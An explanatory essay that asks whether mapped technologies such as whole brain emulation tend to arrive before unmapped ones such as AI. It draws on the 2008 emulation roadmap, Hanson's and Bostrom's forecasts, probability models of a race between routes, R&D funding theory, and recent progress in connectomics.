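# Do technologies with clear roadmaps arrive before those with no known path?

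## What does the claim say, and where did it come from?

Engineers and scientists often have more than one way to pursue the same goal. They may be able to list the remaining steps for one approach and measure progress on each, while nobody knows what steps another approach requires or how many there are. Many people expect the approach with known steps to reach the goal first, which sounds close to common sense. Around 2008, this idea became an argument about how machines would come to match human intelligence.

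The two main candidates at the time were whole brain emulation and artificial intelligence (AI). Whole brain emulation means scanning a human brain in detail and running a software model of it that behaves as the original would. AI, in the usual sense, means writing an intelligent program directly. Emulation was a mapped route because its advocates could list the remaining obstacles as engineering tasks, with some measure of progress on each. AI was unmapped because nobody could say which steps remained or how hard they were.

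### The roadmap of 2008

The roadmap came out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote up the results in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, where both worked. In the introduction, they wrote that emulation looked reachable "by extrapolations of current technology", whereas AI had no "clear metric of how far we are from success". The later argument rests on this contrast.

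They could make a list because of a hypothesis about how little one needs to understand. To emulate a brain, they argued, it should be enough to have a database of its low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. Why a piece of cortex has the organisation it has is a separate question, and one could mostly leave it unanswered. (Mostly, because they concede that researchers need some grasp of function, if only to know which data matter.)

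The work then falls into scanning the brain, translating the scans into a model, and simulating the model. Sandberg and Bostrom broke this down into twenty capabilities, from preserving the tissue and tracing cells to computer storage and a simulated body. Some had numerical requirements. For example, the consensus at the workshop was that scanning would need a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, which could be compared with what microscopes could do at the time. The milestones were simulations of a series of animals, starting with a simple organism such as the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, followed by a snail or an insect, a mouse or a rat, a larger mammal, and finally a human.

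Alongside its engineering tasks, Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap includes a scientific question that nobody could answer in 2008. Emulation works only if the brain has what they call scale separation, meaning a level of detail, coarser than the finest physics, below which an emulator can ignore the particulars. In a computer, for example, an emulator can copy the logic operations without modeling the electric currents beneath them. Turbulent fluids have no such level, and if brains turned out to be like them in this respect, emulation would be infeasible. Money might not do much to settle the question. Sandberg and Bostrom remark that funding can scale up scanners and computers fairly easily but does less for gaps in neuroscience.

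They also did not predict that emulation would come first. They estimated what each level of detail would require, extrapolated the trends in scanning and computing, and worked out the earliest date at which the resources would exist. They thought such a date could help in judging the risk that another technology, such as AI, would overtake emulation.

### From a list to a prediction

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had attended the workshop, did make the prediction. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a blog post defending his book *The Age of Em* (2016), he wrote that emulations ("ems") would arrive before human-level AI built by the usual methods, "even if ems take many centuries". He said this order was central, not his date for ems, which was roughly a century away.

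Hanson's case for emulation was much the same as the roadmap's. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, John Horgan asked how engineers could emulate a brain that scientists cannot explain. Hanson answered that they would need to understand only how each type of cell processes signals. He compared the job to moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer can watch the program, guess how it works and write a new version, or can write an emulator that makes the new computer behave like the old one. Writing the emulator takes no understanding of the program.

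Hanson expected AI to take longer because he thought its progress had been slow, not because it lacked a roadmap. He extrapolated that, at past rates, a typical subfield would need two to four centuries to reach human level. Recent demonstrations did not change his mind, since he remembered earlier ones that had been just as impressive for their day. He was therefore comparing two extrapolations, one century for emulation and several for AI. If he was wrong about the speed of AI, the order could flip, and the error would be in his estimate rather than in any general rule about roadmaps. He was also more guarded with Horgan, telling him that the emulation scenario might not happen and that a one percent chance was enough to justify a book about a scenario.

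Bostrom had helped to set out this contrast, but he drew a quite different conclusion from it. In an article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), he repeated that emulation would need very sophisticated technologies "but no new deep theoretical breakthrough", and added that nobody knew which path would lead to superintelligence first. He made the point more sharply in the second chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, in a passage quoted in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), an online discussion of the book. In the book, Bostrom argued that emulation would not succeed within the next fifteen years or so, because several of the technologies it depends on did not exist yet. He could not rule out AI arriving that soon, because somebody could in principle use an ordinary personal computer to write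 a "seed AI", a modest program able to improve its own design until it became formidable. He thought it conceivable, though unlikely, that somebody would soon work out how to do this.

Bostrom took the list of obstacles as a reason to think that emulation was not close. He also wrote in The Conversation that work on emulation would probably contribute to "neuromorphic" AI, meaning programs that borrow principles from the brain without copying one, before it produced even a crude emulation. If he is right, people following the roadmap to emulation may end up helping the route without a roadmap succeed first.

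Specialists also disagreed. Grace reports a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller that asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence and allowed more than one answer. Of the respondents who had taken part in conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46% picked whole brain emulation, but none of the respondents from the hundred most-cited authors in AI did.

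### The argument over "known-knowns"

Discussing the passage in *Superintelligence*, Grace asked her readers why it is more plausible that a person could sit down and invent human-level AI than invent a way to emulate a brain.

A commenter called leplen answered that ideas move faster than equipment. A theorist with a brilliant insight can start writing the paper the next day, while an experimentalist has to start with a grant application for the apparatus. Another commenter, kgalias, asked why AI should need only a single clever insight, rather than a long programme of insights that would take as much time and money as a long programme of engineering. An anonymous commenter replied using terms from Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary. Emulation was "a series of known-knowns", work that somebody just has to do. AI involved known-unknowns, so nobody could calculate how long it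 would take, and a clever insight might always reveal a cheaper path. kgalias then conceded that AI might come sooner because its timing had "higher variance", but maintained that on average it would still take longer than emulation.

Everyone in the reading group's exchange accepted roughly the same description of the two routes, but that description alone does not settle whether emulation is comparatively near or far. If the steps are known, emulation could be near because only work remains, or far because the work is long and nobody can skip it. The anonymous commenter also simplified the roadmap by saying that emulation needs only "very straightforward advances in imaging and larger supercomputers." This leaves out scale separation, which Sandberg and Bostrom had listed first among their uncertainties.

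### Grind and insight

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, called the two sides of this distinction "grind" and "insight". Grind means applying hard work and resources to a problem, with confidence that they will reach the goal. A problem requires insight when hard work alone won't solve it and somebody has to have a new, unexpected idea. The paper treats the difference as one of degree.

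Grind, in their view, is fairly predictable. Project managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take, as long as they are not directly involved in it. The extreme case is Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, where the efforts of many engineers average out into a smooth curve. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which was unsolved when they wrote. There was no obvious way to predict the date of a proof. If building AI was like solving one or several such problems, then forecasts of its date needed much wider error bars.

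The problem in this example has since been solved. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments, and independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers the next day. It is hard to say whether 17 million lines amount to insight or to grind, which fits the remark about degree. The episode also shows that a problem can be a textbook case of "nobody can say when" and still be only twelve years from its solution.

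Armstrong and colleagues warn that a forecast modelled on grind is more accurate than one modelled on insight only if somebody has made a good case that grind will be enough. They thought the predictions about whole brain emulation were among the few that made this case convincingly. This seems generous, because it was still an open question whether a suitable scale existed, and a negative answer could have sunk the project. Their judgement was also not quite independent, since Sandberg and Bostrom thank Armstrong for comments on the roadmap. Armstrong and colleagues compare only the accuracy of the two kinds of forecast, which gives no reason to think that grind produces a technology sooner.

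### Three claims

The literature, then, contains at least three claims that are easy to mistake for one another.

The order claim, a generalization of Hanson's conclusion, is that the mapped route to a goal tends to arrive before the unmapped one. Because this is a tendency, a single counterexample does not refute it, but it would count against the claim if the unmapped route came first at least half the time in a set of paired routes chosen without regard to outcome.

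The precision claim is that forecasters can predict a technology's arrival date more accurately if it has a clear roadmap. This claim is weaker and closer to what Armstrong and colleagues wrote. It can be true even if the order claim is false, because forecasters could accurately predict that a technology with a roadmap will take longer to arrive than one without. If forecasts for both kinds of technology were equally inaccurate, that would be evidence against the precision claim. Forecasters could correct for roadmaps that always ran late by about the same factor, but if one ran two years late and the next ran forty, roadmaps would be little use for predicting dates.

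The floor claim, which comes from Bostrom, is that the known obstacles on a mapped route set an earliest date for its arrival, while an unmapped route has no such date. The claim could be wrong in two ways. Somebody might find a way around a step that everyone had thought necessary, so that the mapped route arrived before its supposed earliest date. Or an unmapped route might have an earliest date after all, for instance if every plausible version of it needed more computing power than anyone could yet build.

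Some necessary steps are missing from a roadmap, and people discover them only on the way. These hidden obstacles make the mapped route arrive later than forecast, which weakens the claims about precision and order. They don't weaken the claim about the floor, because finding an extra step never makes the earliest possible date any earlier. The floor claim also counts against the order claim, at least over short periods. If Bostrom was right about his fifteen years, AI was the only one of the two routes that could arrive within them. Over longer periods, the likely order has to be calculated from the whole spread of dates for each route.

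### Rules for a fair test

Once a route has succeeded, its steps seem to have been obvious all along. Armstrong and colleagues warn that people even edit their memories to make their old predictions seem correct, and they recommend judging a prediction only by what its author wrote at the time. Whether a route counts as mapped likewise has to depend on documents from before the outcome.

Some cases are hard to classify even with this definition. In 1955 four experts, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. They thought ten people might make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and form abstractions. Armstrong and colleagues judge that the research plan was broken down well and that its estimate would have seemed the most reliable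 available, but the estimate was far too optimistic. The plan was not a roadmap by the definition above, because it divided the subject into topics without measuring how far along each one was. But someone who counted it as one would have another example of a technology with a roadmap arriving decades late, which is a good reason to settle the definition before looking at the results.

The goal, and what counts as reaching it, also needs to be defined in advance. Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of success for emulation start with a parts list and a complete scan, which they state is not itself an emulation. Higher levels require a model that shows basic brain activity, such as a sleeping or waking state, and then one that behaves like a particular individual or can do a normally human job. For AI, the survey that Bostrom cites in The Conversation uses a comparable goal, a machine that can do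 most human professions at least as well as a typical person. We can compare which route arrives first only if both have the same goal and partial progress doesn't count as arrival.

Effort also affects which technology arrives first. Sandberg and Bostrom observed that a mass market pays for better computers, while microscopy and computational neuroscience depend on research budgets and niche uses. A few steps specific to emulation, such as handling large numbers of tissue blocks and identifying cell types automatically, had few researchers and little outside demand, which also made them the hardest to forecast. A route can lose simply because nobody funded it, so each case needs a note of the money and people on either side. But a roadmap can itself affect effort. Sandberg and Bostrom expected large investors to want a plausible path to a profitable emulation before they put money in. If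 a clear roadmap draws funding and the route arrives early as a result, that counts in favor of the order claim.

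## What does probability theory say about such a race?

A floor on a mapped route's arrival time lets a forecaster rule out early dates. To say which of two routes will probably arrive first, the forecaster also has to judge how likely each route is to arrive at each later date. Probability theory can't supply those judgements, but it can turn them into odds that one route arrives before the other, and it shows which parts of the judgements affect those odds.

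### Adding up the stages

The time a mapped route takes is roughly a sum. If *n* stages have to follow one another, and stage *i* takes a time $D_i$ that cannot be shorter than some minimum $d_i$, then the total time $T_M$ satisfies

$$T_M = D_1 + D_2 + \dots + D_n \ \ge\ d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n.$$

The sum of the minimums is the floor. (Some stages can run side by side, as work on microscopes and on computers does. The floor then comes from the longest chain of stages that depend on one another.)

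The total time is also more predictable, relative to its length, than the time for any single stage. Suppose there are sixteen stages, each taking 2.5 years on average with a standard deviation of 3 years, or 120% of the average. A forecast for any one stage is nearly worthless. But if the stages are independent, their variances add, so the total averages 40 years with a standard deviation of 12 years, or 30% of the average. This is probably the best mathematical reason to believe the precision claim.

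This result depends heavily on the stages being independent. If whatever slows one stage slows all the others in the same proportion, the standard deviation of the total is 48 years and the advantage of summing disappears. Real projects fall somewhere between these two cases. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Time Predictions*, a book on how people estimate the length of tasks, give the example of administration, which grows along with the construction work it serves. They also point out that delays lead to more delays, because a late project has more time to run into trouble. Builders started the Sagrada Familia in Barcelona in the early 1880s, and work went slowly enough that a civil war and two world wars could delay it further.

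### A worked example

An unmapped route has no stages whose durations can be added, so a forecaster can only spread the probability widely. Some of it should go on the next few years, because somebody may soon have the missing idea, and a good deal on dates more than a century away. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, is convenient for this. It excludes negative times and has a long tail of late dates, which fits Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's observation that nearly all durations are skewed in that direction. A much narrower lognormal can represent the mapped route.

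Each curve has a median, *m*, and a log-standard deviation, σ, which measures spread as a factor rather than in years. With σ = 0.3, a typical error multiplies or divides the median by about 1.35. With σ = 1.2, the factor is about 3.3.

The unmapped route comes first if the logarithm of its time, $T_U$, is smaller than the logarithm of $T_M$. If the two times are independent, the difference between these logarithms also follows a bell curve, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. Therefore

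$$P(T_U < T_M) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(m_M/m_U)}{\sqrt{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_U^2}}\right),$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

As an invented example, suppose the mapped route has a median of 40 years and a log-standard deviation of 0.3, which gives a 90% range of about 24 to 66 years. Suppose the unmapped route has a median of 60 years and a log-standard deviation of 1.2, which gives a 90% range of about 8 to more than 400 years. The numerator is then ln(40/60) = −0.405 and the denominator is 1.237, so the unmapped route finishes first about 37% of the time.

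The unmapped route wins mostly when it arrives unusually early. It has about a 12% chance of arriving within 15 years, compared with about 0.05% for the mapped route. A strict minimum above 15 years for the mapped route would reduce its chance to zero, with almost no effect on the race. In half of the unmapped route's wins, it arrives within about 21 years.

The mean waiting time is about 42 years for the mapped route and about 123 for the unmapped one, because a few enormous delays pull up the second figure. In the *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* discussion, kgalias maintained that AI would take longer than emulation "on average" despite its higher variance. Even if AI's average wait were three times as long, as the unmapped route's is here, AI could still have better than one chance in three of coming first.

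In this model, however, the route with the earlier median always wins more than half the time, and wider uncertainty only brings the odds closer to even. Doubling the unmapped route's log-standard deviation to 2.4 raises its chance from 37% to 43%, and halving it to 0.6 lowers the chance to 27%. The claim that mapped routes arrive first therefore amounts to a claim that they have earlier medians. The definition of a roadmap does not guarantee this, because the list of known steps may be very long.

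The ratio of the medians matters more than their length in years. If the unmapped median is three times the mapped one, the unmapped route has about a 19% chance of arriving first, whether the medians are 40 and 120 years or 100 and 300. Hanson's extrapolations were in roughly this ratio, with a century for emulation and two to four centuries for AI. A forecaster who accepted them as medians, with the spreads used here, should still have given AI almost a one in five chance of arriving first.

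### Several long shots at once

"The unmapped route" is often a label for several approaches that different people pursue at the same time. If the mapped date is fixed at 40 years to keep the arithmetic simple, one unmapped approach with the distribution above has a 63% chance of not arriving earlier. With three independent approaches, the chance that none arrives earlier is 0.63 cubed, or about 25%, so the chance that at least one does is about 75%. With two, it is 60%. At least one approach will therefore probably arrive before the mapped technology, even though each has a median date 20 years later than the roadmap's. Letting the mapped date vary again lowers the 75% by only a percentage point or so.

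Three approaches to the same problem are unlikely to be independent, though. They may all need the same computing power, the same data or the same missing idea. If the logarithms of their arrival times have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one arrives before the 40-year date falls from 75% to about 61%. If they all depend on exactly the same thing, they are effectively one approach and the chance is back at 37%. Anyone who argues that one team will succeed soon because many are trying therefore needs to show that the teams could fail for different reasons.

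Computing power may also speed up or delay both routes together. A correlation ρ between them subtracts $2\rho\sigma_M\sigma_U$ from the variance in the formula, but even ρ = 0.8 only lowers the unmapped route's chance of arriving first from 37% to 34%.

Computing power could also delay the unmapped route. Suppose no unmapped approach can work on the computers available before year 20. The unmapped route's chance of arriving within 15 years drops from 12% to zero, but its chance of winning stays at about 37%, because the mapped route has only about a 1% chance of arriving before year 20. Somebody who has the idea in year 10 has to wait ten years for the hardware but still usually beats the mapped route. The hardware would have to come much later to change the odds. If it arrived in year 40, and the mapped route did not need it, the unmapped route would win about 22% of the time.

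### What happens when people list the steps

The example assumes that 40 years is the true median, but a date from a roadmap may well be earlier than the median. One reason is that people often estimate the most likely length of each stage, and when durations are skewed, those lengths do not add up to the most likely total. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen illustrate this with a drive to work that most often takes 30 minutes but averages 40, because some trips take much longer. Over 200 trips, the most likely times add up to 6,000 minutes, while the driver can expect to spend about 8,000. If a roadmap's 40 years came from a sum like this, with the same skew, a realistic figure would be about 53 years. The unmapped route's chance would then rise to 46%, even if the roadmap had left out no steps.

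People do forget steps, and they are slow to learn from it. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for the habit of confidently expecting one's own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) measured it in 37 psychology students who were finishing their theses. On average, the students predicted they would need 33.9 more days but took 55.5. These averages exclude four students who still had not finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third of the students finished by their best-estimate date, and slightly more than half missed even the date they had predicted assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could.

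Buehler and colleagues found that people making such predictions mostly imagine how the present task will go and do not consult their own past. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* gives the example of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline.

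Hidden obstacles have the same effect on a roadmap. If they raise the mapped route's median from 40 years to 60, an overrun of 50%, the original race becomes even. The students' average overrun was 64%. A thesis is not much like a brain scanner, but the comparison gives some idea of how small an error would remove the mapped route's advantage.

The forecast for the unmapped technology may also be too early, and if both medians are delayed by the same factor, the odds don't change. Medians of 60 and 90 years give the same 37% as medians of 40 and 60. The planning fallacy therefore weakens the claim about order only if forecasters underestimate mapped routes by a larger factor. Perhaps they do, since people with a detailed plan tend to imagine everything going to plan. But people can be optimistic without a roadmap too. The Dartmouth proposers hoped for a significant advance in two months.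 Forecasts can also be much too early and still put projects in roughly the right order. The students' predictions were bad, but they had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so those who expected to take longest generally did.

People might hope to correct a plan by breaking it down further. In *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas describe an experiment by Kruger and Evans (2004) in which people predicted how many days their Christmas shopping would take. Those who first listed everyone they planned to buy presents for gave longer estimates. In another study, reported by Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, people expected formatting a document to take about eight and a half minutes, but about 13 after being reminded what the job included, such as inserting special characters.

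Whether this "unpacking" lengthens an estimate depends on which steps people list. Hadjichristidis and colleagues gave 152 students a similar formatting task, and mentioning only italics and boldface, which are quick to add, shortened their estimates. They also asked 101 students how long it would take to get ready for a date. Those reminded of the last step, putting on the chosen clothes, gave shorter estimates than those reminded of the first, taking off their jogging clothes. Mentioning typical steps, which people would have thought of anyway, made no difference.

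Detailed planning can even make people more optimistic. Yudkowsky's *Planning Fallacy* describes a different Christmas-shopping study, in which people who described where, when and how they would shop expected to finish earlier than people who only named a date. The second group expected to finish four days before Christmas, on average, and both groups finished three days before.

The correction may be even weaker for a roadmap that spans decades. In *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, Moher found across five studies that unpacking a task lengthens time estimates less when the task is in the distant future, because people think about its steps more abstractly. Carney (2023) found that unpacking lengthens estimates only when the uncertainty comes from chance rather than ignorance, and much of the uncertainty about a new technology comes from ignorance. If these results carry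 over from personal tasks to research programmes, which is far from certain, dividing a forty-year plan into smaller steps will do little to correct its predicted date.

Multiplying the chances of each step on a list can also make success look less likely than it is. If each of the twenty capabilities on Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap has a 90% chance, the product is 12%. But the multiplication is valid only if each 90% is the chance of success given that all the earlier steps have worked. After fifteen successes, the sixteenth step should look more likely to succeed than it did at the start, since the project evidently has money and capable people. The 12% figure is also correct only if every step is indispensable. If engineers find a way around half of the failures, each step has an effective chance of 95% and the product is 36%.

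The plan as a whole can still rest on a mistake that careful estimates of the twenty steps would not reveal. Armstrong and colleagues classify a plan as a conditional prediction: if somebody carries it out, it will succeed. They add that exposing the hidden assumptions behind a prediction usually increases the uncertainty, because the prediction no longer covers futures in which those assumptions are false. Scale separation is one such assumption for emulation. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the mapped route in the worked example depends on a false assumption and never arrives, and that the unmapped route does arrive eventually. The unmapped route then arrives first in all of those cases and in 37% of the rest, or about 50% overall.

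### Paying for more than one route

Funders influence these odds because they decide how many approaches to try and in what order. Richard Nelson, an economist who worked at the RAND Corporation, studied when it is worth developing several designs at once. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, describes an example from Nelson's 1961 paper in which an air force wants a new fighter aircraft. It can build and test a prototype for $10 million in 20 months, and the test will show whether the design is good or poor. There is a 40% chance that the design is good, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months. A poor design needs another $100 million and 50 months.

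With a single prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two prototypes side by side, the chance of at least one good design rises to 64%, and the expected cost and time fall to $88 million and 50.8 months. A third prototype saves more time but raises the expected cost, although it is still worth building if each month of delay costs $1 million.

In an earlier RAND memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) thought the case for parallel work was clearest when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which alternative is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. At least the first two conditions often hold for unmapped routes. Scherer objects that Nelson overlooked the option of trying designs one after another and abandoning the poor ones. Trying up to three prototypes in turn has an expected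 cost of only $80.4 million, but the expected time is 65.7 months. The main reason to pay for parallel work is therefore speed, and funders will want more of it when the goal is valuable. They may well pay for three long shots instead of one, which in the worked example raised the unmapped side's chances from 37% to as much as 75%.

As Scherer recounts, the United States initially supported in parallel five methods of producing fissionable material for the atomic bomb, at an expected cost of about $100 million each, and took four of them into production. Their ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was among the favourites in December 1941, but by the following November the authorities had cancelled its production plant. Capable people assessed these engineering projects, yet they could not keep a stable ranking for a year.

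*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) showed that a funder who can try only one route at a time may do better to start with the riskier one. In its example, a firm wants a cheaper way to make a product and can develop either of two processes. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and yields savings of 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and yields 240 with a probability of 20% and otherwise nothing. The interest rate is 10% per period. If the firm can develop only one process, alpha has an expected value of 55.5 and omega 19.7. If it can try both in turn, the expected value is slightly higher when it starts with omega (56.3) than when it starts with alpha (55.9).

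This is because the first result determines whether the firm needs the other project. If omega succeeds, the firm can stop without paying for alpha, and if it fails, the firm can still try alpha. A firm that starts with alpha and gets only 55 will still find omega worth trying, so starting with alpha often only delays that attempt.

Weitzman proved that in such problems the searcher should first explore the option with the highest "reservation price", and stop once the best reward found so far exceeds the reservation price of every remaining option. An option's reservation price is the guaranteed reward that would make the searcher indifferent between accepting it and paying to explore the option. It is about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha, so the searcher should explore omega first. Spreading out an option's possible rewards raises its reservation price if the best outcomes get better. Making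 poor outcomes worse has no effect, because the searcher can fall back on something else.

Omega goes first because its success is worth more than twice as much as alpha's best result, so the example is weak evidence that funders should generally try the unmapped route first. When all the options lead to the same prize and delay doesn't reduce its value, Weitzman's rule reduces to trying the one with the highest probability of success per dollar, and riskiness alone is no reason to try an option first. An unmapped route can still win if an attempt is cheap enough, as it would be for Bostrom's lone programmer with a personal computer. The rule also assumes that the options are independent and that the searcher can neither work on two at once nor abandon a project halfway, and somebody paying for long shots would normally want to do both.

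## Did brain mapping or machine learning reach machine intelligence first?

Machine learning has come far closer than brain mapping. Large language models already write fluent prose and working software, while the most advanced brain emulation is a simulated fruit fly that walks and grooms itself but cannot form memories. People still disagree about whether any AI system can do most human jobs as well as a typical person.

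One case of an unmapped route arriving first is weak evidence about the general rule. The history of brain emulation is more informative because Sandberg and Bostrom listed its steps in 2008, and we can compare their list with what happened.

### From a brain to a program

Emulation starts with a dead brain. Technicians preserve the tissue's structure with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The images have to be sharp enough to show synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Software then lines up the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice to reconstruct its three-dimensional shape. The software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two into one, so people have to check the results, which is called proofreading. Once they know which neurons each synapse joins,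 they have a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections.

To simulate a brain from its connectome, modellers must add rules for how each neuron behaves. They write an equation for a neuron's response to the signals it receives, then choose values for such things as how strongly each synapse acts and how quickly the neuron recovers after firing. They can then run all the equations together on a computer, ideally with a simulated body so that the model can move and sense.

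The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts another step before all of these. Researchers must first record the activity of a living brain to get the numbers for the equations.

### The dates in the roadmap

The earliest dates in the roadmap depend on how much detail a model of the human brain needs. For example, a model of spiking neurons, which signal with brief electrical pulses, has about 10¹⁵ connections. Storing these at eight bytes each takes 8,000 terabytes of memory, which Sandberg and Bostrom expected to cost $1 million by 2019.

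The consensus at their workshop was that emulation would need either this level of detail, the electrical state of each small compartment of a neuron, or the chemistry inside the compartments as well. These are the years in which they expected $1 million to buy enough computing for a human brain:

| Level of detail | Memory | Processing, if supercomputer trends continue | Processing, if ordinary computer trends continue |
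|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 2019 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical state of compartments | 2019 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Chemistry of compartments | 2029 | 2044 | 2087 |

They concluded that if modelling the brain at the electrical level was enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulation of simple mammals a decade or two earlier. They saw no obstacle to trying to emulate invertebrates straight away. They thought the most likely causes of delay were a lack of computing power and a lack of money for large scanning facilities.

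Computing power has not been the main problem so far. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes a simulation that researchers at Fudan University in China ran in 2024 with about 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. It used 14,000 graphics processors and ran at 1/120 of natural speed. Their computer could just about hold a model of a human brain, but they had no map of one, so they guessed the wiring from an MRI scan and included only a fraction of the synapses.

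For decades, computers have been fast enough to simulate the neurons of small animals. Schons notes that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, and the worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons.

### Forty years of connectomes

The worm was the first animal to have its nervous system mapped. White and colleagues published the map in 1986, after about 15 years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and wasn't powerful enough, so they traced the neurons on printed images with coloured pens. They combined sections from several worms to make the map. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, or about $5 million in total.

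Researchers did not finish mapping the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, until 2024. By then software did the first round of tracing, but people still spent 33 person-years correcting it, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). At the worm's price per neuron, mapping the fly's brain would have cost $2.3 billion. Recent projects on small animals have cost about $100 per neuron, a rate that would bring the total to $14 million.

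In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain's *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* announced a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made by the research institute HHMI Janelia, Google and their partners. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so a modeller can follow commands from the brain towards the muscles. *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the map has 166,700 neurons and took ten years to make, with 44 person-years of proofreading.

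Mapping a mammal's brain is a much bigger job. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, nearly 29,000 times the volume of a fly brain, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024). The largest piece of mouse brain densely reconstructed so far is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which the MICrONS project published in 2025. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and proofreaders have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The largest human sample is about the same size, and proofreaders have finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

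In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. Schons reports that, by this estimate, 20 electron microscopes could collect the images in about five years for $200–300 million, but proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion. Wellcome's *scaling connectomics* page gives the labour as about 100,000 person-years, some 3,000 times what the fly brain needed. Sandberg and Bostrom had listed tracing among their twenty capabilities and correctly expected that automating it would be harder than improving the microscopes.

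### How machine learning made the maps cheaper

Following a neuron through thousands of grey images is a pattern recognition problem, which machine learning is good at. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) is an online discussion of a proposed crash programme to emulate a human brain. One participant says that in 2017 deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, began to speed up the processing of brain images substantially.

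The biggest recent gain came from PATHFINDER, a tracing tool that Google Research released in 2025. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, to judge whether a shape looks like a real neuron. When the software proposes joining two fragments, the network scores the resulting shape and rejects it if it is implausible. Schons says this cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the cost of proofreading would fall from $7–21 billion to roughly $90–260 million, about the same as the cost of imaging.

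Researchers also use expansion microscopy, in which they soak brain tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies and swell it to as much as twenty times its size, so that an ordinary light microscope can pick out synapses. They can then stain particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly cannot show. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organisation, is using this to give each neuron its own combination of protein labels, in effect a colour, so that software can match up the pieces of each neuron. Schons thinks these advances together could produce a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million, although elsewhere in the same essay he puts the cost in the low hundreds of millions.

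Machine learning, which had no roadmap, therefore shortened the planned route to brain emulation. But this help could hardly have let emulation arrive first, because it comes only as AI improves, and it speeds up emulation most in the futures where AI is already early.

### What the wiring leaves out

Cheaper maps don't solve the whole problem. The worm's map has existed since 1986, and nobody has turned it into a faithful worm. The difficulty is visible even in one of the simplest equations for a neuron, the "leaky integrate-and-fire" model:

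$$\tau \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -(V_i - V_{\text{rest}}) + \sum_j w_{ij}\, s_j(t)$$

Here $V_i$ is the voltage of neuron *i*, which drifts back to a resting value over a time of about τ. The signals $s_j$ from other neurons push it up or down according to the weights $w_{ij}$, and when it crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. A connectome gives $A_{ij}$, the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, but not the weights, τ or the threshold. Mineault adds that it leaves out how long a signal takes to cross each synapse. Much of this depends on which proteins are present, and an electron microscope shows very little about them.

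Some signals bypass synapses. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can reach neurons with no direct connection to the one that released them. Randi and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of such signals across 23,433 pairs of neurons by switching on neurons with light and watching how others in the worm's head responded. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the signals often took different paths from those the wiring predicted.

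One remedy is to record neurons in a living animal and adjust the equations until the model's activity matches, but the best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it crawls. Schons explains that a crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that no current software can follow. Larval zebrafish have far more neurons but are easier to record, and researchers have recorded activity across about 80% of their brains.

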